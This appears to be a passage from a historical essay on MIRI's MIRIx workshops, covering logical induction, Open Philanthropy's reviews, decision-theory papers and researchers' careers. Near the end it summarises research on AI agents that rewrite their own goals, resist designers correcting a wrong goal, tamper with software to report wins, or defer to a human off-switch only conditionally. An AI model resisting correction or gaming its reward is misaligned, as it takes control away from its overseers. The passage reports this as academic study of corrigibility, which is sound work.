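- **Trader:** a sequence of strategies, one per day. The strategy for day n fixes how many shares to buy or sell in each of finitely many sentences, at that day's prices. These numbers must be continuous functions of the prices up to and including day n. A trader is efficient if a program can write down its nth strategy in polynomial time.
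- **Exploitation:** call a labelling of all sentences as true or false plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Work out what the trader's cash and shares are worth under each plausible labelling. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all plausible labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor, and its prices serve as probabilities.

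The definition values a trader's shares before anyone has settled the sentences, so a trader can profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is in the deductive process, every plausible labelling makes the 20 shares worth at least $10. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

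### Selling the Benford sentences

Suppose a market prices every sentence of the form "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" at 0.50, but only 30.1% of these sentences are true. A trader sells one share of each. After 1,000 sentences have settled, the trader has taken in $500 and paid out about $301, a gain of about $199. At a price of 0.301, the expected gain would be zero.

The market does not need the right frequency built in. For any margin of error, however small, some efficient trader sells whenever the price is more than that margin above 0.301, and another buys whenever it is more than that margin below. If prices stayed wrong, one of these traders would get rich.

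Late settlement complicates this. Suppose a sentence sold on day n is settled on day 10n, which is quick for these sentences. A trader that sells one share every day has 100 settled sales on day 1,000, with a gain of about $20, and 900 open ones. Under some plausible labelling all 900 are true, which would cost the trader $450 more than it received for them. Its lowest plausible value is then about −$430, and by day 10,000 it is about −$4,300. This value falls without bound, so the trader does not exploit the market, even though each batch of sales eventually makes money.

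A patient trader avoids the problem by waiting for each sale to settle before making the next, as EvOp does when it compares forecasters. It never has more than 50 cents at stake on an open sale, and it still gains about 20 cents per sentence on average. The frequency of true sentences among those it sells stays near 0.301, provided that the Benford sentences form an irreducible pattern. The trader therefore exploits the market, but its sales fall on days 1, 10, 100 and so on, and it has 1,000 settled sales only on day 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The criterion rules out prices that stay wrong forever, but it gives no useful limit on how long they can stay wrong.

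### Why suitable prices exist

The market's prices have to take account of the traders' strategies, which depend on the prices, so this could be circular. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Buying χ makes money if the price is below 50 cents, and selling it makes money otherwise. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore make money at any price.

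A continuous strategy cannot switch like that. If it buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between where it does neither. For example, a strategy that buys 100 × (0.50 − price) shares, with negative numbers meaning sales, buys one share at 49 cents, sells one at 51 cents and does nothing at 50 cents. The market can set the price at that point. If a strategy buys at every price, the market can set the price at $1, where the strategy has nothing to gain. For many sentences at once, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices that work for all of them.

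The construction combines every efficient trader into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and chooses prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain. It has to cap each trader's losses, since otherwise they could cancel out another trader's winnings. The result is a computable logical inductor for any deductive process.

### What became of the 2014 problem

A logical inductor meets both demands that MIRI had separated. If a sequence of sentences looks random to every reasoner with the same running time, the inductor's prices for them converge to the right frequency, such as 10% for "the nth digit of π is a 7". It is also coherent in the limit. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. If the prices of φ and "not φ" settled at values adding up to 0.90, a trader could buy both every day for 90 cents and hold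 a pair of shares worth $1 under every plausible labelling.

The prices also reflect logical patterns early. If a program can generate a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, the price of the nth theorem on day n converges to $1, no matter how long its proof is. Unlike the first Benford algorithm, a market can reprice every sentence every day.

Logical induction also avoids the flaw that made the Los Angeles group's first proposal fail. Conditioning a logical inductor on a new axiom such as "A implies B" in the ordinary way produces a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms.

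Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from such a reasoner. They designed theirs for only two, being computable and being hard to exploit, and derived ten others. The best argument that being hard to exploit captures something general about good reasoning is that so many separate properties follow from it. One of the remaining five, coming to believe every universal statement as its instances accumulate, cannot be combined with computability and limit coherence. The algorithm entirely lacks two more, efficiency and the ability to concentrate on questions that matter for a decision. They call it "ultimately impractical". In a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

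Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor wrote *Logical Induction*, and all five gave MIRI as their affiliation. Demski was not a co-author, although the paper uses his 2012 framework and he co-wrote *Inductive Coherence*. Garrabrant's history mentions no MIRIx meeting after the months spent on the Benford test. The Los Angeles group deserves credit for one of the two problems that led to the theory, but MIRI developed the theory itself. By October 2016, the paper had already prompted four follow-up posts on the Forum and discussions on the blogs Shtetl-Optimized and n-Category Café (MIRI 2016).

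### Open Philanthropy's assessment

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It had considered a two-year grant of $1.5 million a year. To assess the research, it had asked MIRI for five noteworthy recent results, four of which concerned logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, the paper on unbounded delays, a draft by Vanessa Kosoy on "optimal predictors", and the then-unpublished work on logical induction. The Benford paper was not on the list. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors and two outside experts reviewed each of the three written papers. Logical induction had no outside review because MIRI asked to keep it confidential. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy and Paul Christiano, one of the advisors, reviewed it after an in-person presentation.

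The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the one paper on another subject. The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They also doubted its relevance, and agreed strongly that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That objection has gained the most force, since deep learning now underlies the most capable systems. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisors.

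Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, conceded much of the technical criticism and agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delays was particularly compelling on its own. MIRI was interested because the simplest ways to meet the two demands did not fit together, and attempts to combine them had led to logical induction. One outside reviewer had found gaps in a central proof of the delays paper, and Taylor supplied clarifications. The reviewer also asked why the paper had not used a standard method that weights forecasters by their past performance. Soares replied that this method fails on the growing runs of coin flips, which is why the paper includes that example.

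Soares conceded less about the value of the whole approach. An internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* argued that safety depends on whether a particular system behaves reasonably with the computing power it has, which a guarantee about unlimited computing power doesn't establish. An inductively coherent system could be certain of something false today, as long as more computation would correct it. The reviewer preferred work like double Q-learning, a change to a common reinforcement learning algorithm that removes its tendency to overestimate. Soares thought such work was worthwhile but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI. He attributed the disagreement to two other questions: how hard it is to align very capable systems without a principled understanding of their reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI people build first. The reviewer's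 objection also applies to logical induction, since its guarantees concern the long run too.

Open Philanthropy revised its view of the research's quality more than its view of its usefulness. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) cites a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy called this a significant update, and now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had by then made several other grants in the field. Its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical on balance. When it added about $2.65 million in 2019, it saw the basic arguments for and against much as before.

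## What did other groups write, and who went on to alignment research?

Sam Eisenstat organised a MIRIx workshop at the University of Waterloo in Canada on 7 February 2015 and emailed a report to the local LessWrong mailing list that night, copying James Cook, who helped MIRI run the program. Eisenstat (2015) wrote in *MIRIxUW workshop report* that four people came and discussed three texts on logical uncertainty. These were a 2012 text by Fallenstein, another from 2012 by Demski, and Paul Christiano's 2014 paper *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*. The group spent most of the day reading Christiano's paper and discussing whatever they found interesting or confusing.

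### Meetings for study

At the workshop, Eisenstat explained why priors closely related to Fallenstein's are dogmatic, and conjectured that Fallenstein's own prior is dogmatic too. The email doesn't define the word or give the argument. In work on logical uncertainty, a dogmatic prior is usually one that gives probability 0 or 1 to a sentence that the axioms leave open. Such a prior can't learn about that sentence. If P(φ) = 0, then

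P(φ | E) = P(φ and E) / P(E) = 0

for any evidence E that has a positive probability. The reasoner also can't adopt φ as a new axiom by ordinary conditioning, because it would have to divide by P(φ).

The group also worked out why Christiano's updating rule optimises a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far one set of numbers is from another. For a smooth convex function F, it is

D(p, q) = F(p) − F(q) − ∇F(q) · (p − q).

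If F is the sum of squares, D is the ordinary squared distance. Eisenstat didn't record the group's reasoning, but a standard property of these divergences gives a good reason. Suppose a reasoner gives probability 0.6 to both φ and "not φ", then notices that the two must add up to 1. The nearest pair that does is 0.5 and 0.5. If φ is true, the correct pair is 1 and 0, and moving to 0.5 and 0.5 reduces the squared distance from the correct pair from 0.52 to 0.50. The reduction is the same if φ is false. Moving to the nearest permitted beliefs therefore brings the reasoner closer to the truth, whatever the truth is. The coherence proof for Garrabrant's first prior relied on the same fact, with a logarithmic score in place of squared distance.

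One participant, Tobias, noticed a link between quantum logic and Christiano's definition of "trivial equivalence", which concerns the sentences a reasoner should treat as interchangeable. In quantum logic, "A and (B or C)" is not always equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". A reasoner with little computing time might do better with a logic like this because it would have to respect fewer equivalences. Eisenstat thought it would be interesting to try quantum logic in Christiano's framework, but the email reports no attempt.

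Eisenstat's main practical conclusion was that the group should help people learn first-order logic, which came up throughout the reading. Eisenstat offered to lecture on logic and passed on a textbook recommendation from Nate Soares of MIRI, but had read only a few of the book's later chapters, so couldn't really vouch for it. This was a study meeting, and many others probably were too, since MIRI was willing to pay for a group of friends to read its papers together.

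A student who posts as Jozdien started a MIRIx group at college in April 2021. Most members were very new to the subject, and Jozdien wrote up sessions partly to review them. *Insufficient Values* (Jozdien, Abraham and Francis, 2021) summarises a session on coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and then act on the wishes that converge. The group listed known problems with the proposal. For example, human values may not converge, and simulating everyone in enough detail would probably take too many resources.

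Jose and colleagues then offered their own argument, which they called speculative. Alignment researchers often divide the problem into outer alignment (choosing an objective that people would be happy with) and inner alignment (getting the trained system to pursue it). The group argued that a system could succeed at both and still fail, because human values contain contradictions that neither people nor a model of a person can be relied on to resolve well. Commenters replied that newer proposals mostly aim for a system that does specific tasks and leaves people in control, so it doesn't need a complete account of human values. Jozdien largely accepted this and conceded that the rest of the argument was probably not very new.

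The workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was quite different, because it was a consultation among experts who already worked on the risks of advanced technology. It would therefore be misleading to count their later careers as a result of MIRIx. Besides Bostrom, Ord and Christiano, FHI listed Katja Grace of MIRI, Daniel Dewey, Nick Beckstead, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Mark Gubrud. FHI's short notice mentions comments on the technical agenda and new research ideas, but doesn't describe them.

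### Two papers from Canberra

The Canberra group's meetings led to research papers. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) state that their work on *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* started at a MIRIxCanberra workshop. They wanted a decision theory for an agent that is part of its environment and whose choices can therefore be evidence about things it cannot see.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Write s for the hidden state (full or empty), a for the action, e for the outcome and u(e) for its value. The two main theories choose the action that maximises these sums over all s and e:

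- Evidential decision theory: Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a) × u(e)
- Causal decision theory: Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s) × u(e)

Evidential and causal decision theory differ only in whether the action changes the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the box is equally likely to be full or empty beforehand. Under evidential theory, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Under causal theory, the probability of a full box stays at 1/2 whichever action the agent takes, so taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000.

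Earlier work had considered single decisions. Everitt and colleagues found that evidential decision theory splits into two versions when an agent makes a series of decisions, because the agent can treat either its next action or its whole plan as evidence. Their example is a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Both kinds of evidential agent would refuse to pet the kitten, because petting it would be evidence of infection. An agent that treats its whole plan as evidence concludes from this planned refusal that it is probably healthy, so it skips the doctor. An agent that considers only its next action can't yet draw that conclusion, so it pays for the visit.

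The three authors proved that causal theory doesn't split. A causal agent treats its future actions as interventions, so it learns nothing from them about the present. It can still benefit from binding itself. In one version of Newcomb's problem, it can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes, and it will sign if it can do so before the prediction. The fine is larger than the $1,000 it would gain from the second box, so it will take one box. The predictor will expect this, so the agent will probably end up with about $700,000 instead of $1,000.

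Everitt and colleagues judged the theories by how much utility their agents get. Causal agents do worse in the Newcomb problems, and evidential agents do worse in the parasite problems, so they concluded that neither theory is the final answer. Their framework also doesn't cover an agent playing against a copy of itself, where the two decisions are logically linked but neither causes the other. They published the paper in the proceedings of a 2015 conference on algorithmic decision theory. In October, Everitt also posted a link to it under the name tom4everitt, probably as one of the link submissions that the Forum accepted from newcomers. The post drew no comments.

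The following year, Everitt, Filan and colleagues asked in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) whether an agent that can rewrite its own code will want to change its goals. The paper "grew out of a MIRIx workshop", almost certainly in Canberra, since all four authors were at the Australian National University and MIRI lists Everitt as the Canberra contact. They thank two "non-author" participants, which implies that the four also attended.

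Their example is a chess program that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it multiplies the value of each later step by 0.9, and expects an average reward of 0.5 if it keeps playing properly. Its total is then 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. What it does about the bug depends on how its designers defined expected value:

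- A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. Using the bug is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so it stops caring about chess.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but doesn't take into account that a modification changes its later actions. All modifications look equally good to it, and it may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and predicts what its modified self would do. That self would no longer try to win, so if the average reward fell to 0.1, using the bug would be worth only 1. It leaves its goal alone.

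Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the agent's original goal in the situations the agent actually reaches. Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification, which left open whether all optimal policies do. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the definition comes close to requiring it. The description of how the other two definitions go wrong is probably more useful to a designer.

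The theorem also implies that if the designers specify the wrong goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it, which is the corrigibility problem from MIRI's agenda. It does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess software to make it report wins.

Everitt and Hutter returned to corrigibility with three co-authors in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), which isn't known to have come from a MIRIx meeting. The paper studies a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a human decide. The human knows whether the action is good but chooses correctly only with probability p. If the robot thinks the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, acting is worth 0.2 on average, and letting the human decide is worth 0.6p − 0.4(1 − p), or p − 0.4. The robot should therefore defer only if p is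 above 0.6. Uncertainty about its goal gives the robot a reason to accept correction, but not if it thinks people make too many mistakes.

### Posts by participants

Like the first Canberra paper, Eisenstat's best documented result is about what would happen if an agent acted differently, but here the agent is a known program. If the program will take action 2, then "it takes action 1" is false. In ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so "if it takes action 1, it gets 10 points" and "if it takes action 1, it gets nothing" are both true.

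At a MIRI workshop on decision theory on 4–6 May 2015, Garrabrant conjectured that proof lengths could separate sensible statements of this kind from silly ones. Under his conjecture, ψ is a legitimate consequence of supposing φ if the shortest proof of "φ implies ψ" is much shorter than that of "φ implies not ψ". Most participants thought this could not be right, but they kept failing to find a good counterexample and began calling it the "Trolljecture".

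Eisenstat soon found a counterexample and simplified it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The agent looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that action 1 would bring 10 points. It takes action 1 if such a proof exists and action 2 otherwise. Action 2 brings 5 points. Action 1 brings 10 points if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not.

PA is consistent, so action 1 would intuitively bring 10 points. Yet PA proves that it would bring 0:

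1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then its search succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 brings 10 points.
2. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 10 points by taking action 1. This can happen only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent, and action 1 brings 0 points.

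PA can't prove that action 1 would bring anything other than 0, because it can't prove its own consistency. The conjecture therefore gives the wrong answer. To address the objection that the conjecture was meant to compare two proofs that both exist, Eisenstat limited the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. The length of the proof that action 1 brings 0 then grows only like log n. Any proof that action 1 brings 10 must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

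Eisenstat traced the error to step 1, an inference from the action back to the search that caused it. Causal decision theory avoids this by using P(s) instead of P(s | a), which cuts the link from the action back to its causes. The example shows that nobody had a good way to do the same for logical facts.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes an attempted repair from a later MIRI workshop. The repair assumes both that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. These assumptions contradict each other, but one can quickly derive 10 points from them by reading the program, whereas deriving 0 requires a proof of Gödel's theorem, so the repaired conjecture gives the intuitive answer. According to an update to the post, however, Eisenstat refuted it as well. *Counterfactual Induction* still uses the idea, building counterfactuals based on proof length into a variant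 of logical induction. The exchange counts as participant posts because the conjecture and its repair came out of MIRI's own workshops, even though Eisenstat had run a MIRIx meeting three months before it began.

Another participant post returned to the Los Angeles group's problem. Vanessa Kosoy, a contact for the Tel Aviv group, proved that "optimal predictor schemes" pass a form of the Benford test. Roughly, a predictor is optimal if no other efficient predictor has a noticeably smaller average squared error. If sentences are true at random with frequency p, always answering q gives an expected squared error of

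p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

For p = 0.301, the expected squared error is about 0.250 for an answer of 0.5 and about 0.210 for an answer of 0.301. If no efficient program can find a further pattern in the sentences, none can do noticeably better than always answering p, so an optimal predictor must be close to p on nearly all of them. Rare exceptions are allowed, whereas Garrabrant's algorithm has to converge to p on the whole sequence.

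### Who stayed in the field?

Garrabrant is the clearest case of a MIRIx group leading to a career, since MIRI took him on to write up the solution to a problem he had proposed to the Los Angeles group. The case is weaker for Demski, who had published a prior over logical sentences two years before MIRIx existed and might well have continued without it. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists both as affiliated with MIRI in November 2017. MIRI also credits them with *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

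Eisenstat followed roughly the route that MIRI had hoped for, from a local group to MIRI's workshops and then to MIRI, although it took more than two years. MIRI still listed Eisenstat as working at Google at a workshop in March 2017, but by November Eisenstat's affiliation was MIRI. Eisenstat could already explain results about logical priors to the others at Waterloo, so MIRIx probably did more to bring Eisenstat to MIRI's attention than to teach Eisenstat the subject.

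The Canberra workshops clearly influenced what people worked on, but it is less clear whether they influenced careers. Hutter had studied idealised agents for years, so his colleagues had reason to take up these questions anyway. Everitt was still working on decision theory in 2023, when he co-wrote *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), which uses causal models to compare causal, evidential and functional decision theory. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, gave the keynote at a 2024 meeting of alignment researchers (Tan, 2024, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*).

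Vladimir Mikulik took part in MIRIx as the contact for the Oxford group, but there is no evidence that it influenced him. He, Garrabrant and three others wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which introduced the distinction between inner and outer alignment that Jozdien's group discussed two years later. Mikulik and Garrabrant had both been active in MIRIx, but nothing shows that the paper began in a MIRIx group.

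In 2024, MIRI discontinued MIRIx and parted ways with its agent foundations team, which included Garrabrant and Demski. By then, MIRI's main aims were to make a halt to AI development more likely and to improve public understanding of the danger. Its leaders considered refocusing the team, or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided on a complete separation. A MIRI employee explained that the leadership no longer had enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee still thought it was good that the work existed. One critic objected that a pause in AI development is useful only if researchers use the extra time to solve the kind of problems the team worked on.

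Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) to give the former team a new institution. AFFINE applied for a grant on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little. The researchers had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, and it looked as though they would have to apply for funding individually.
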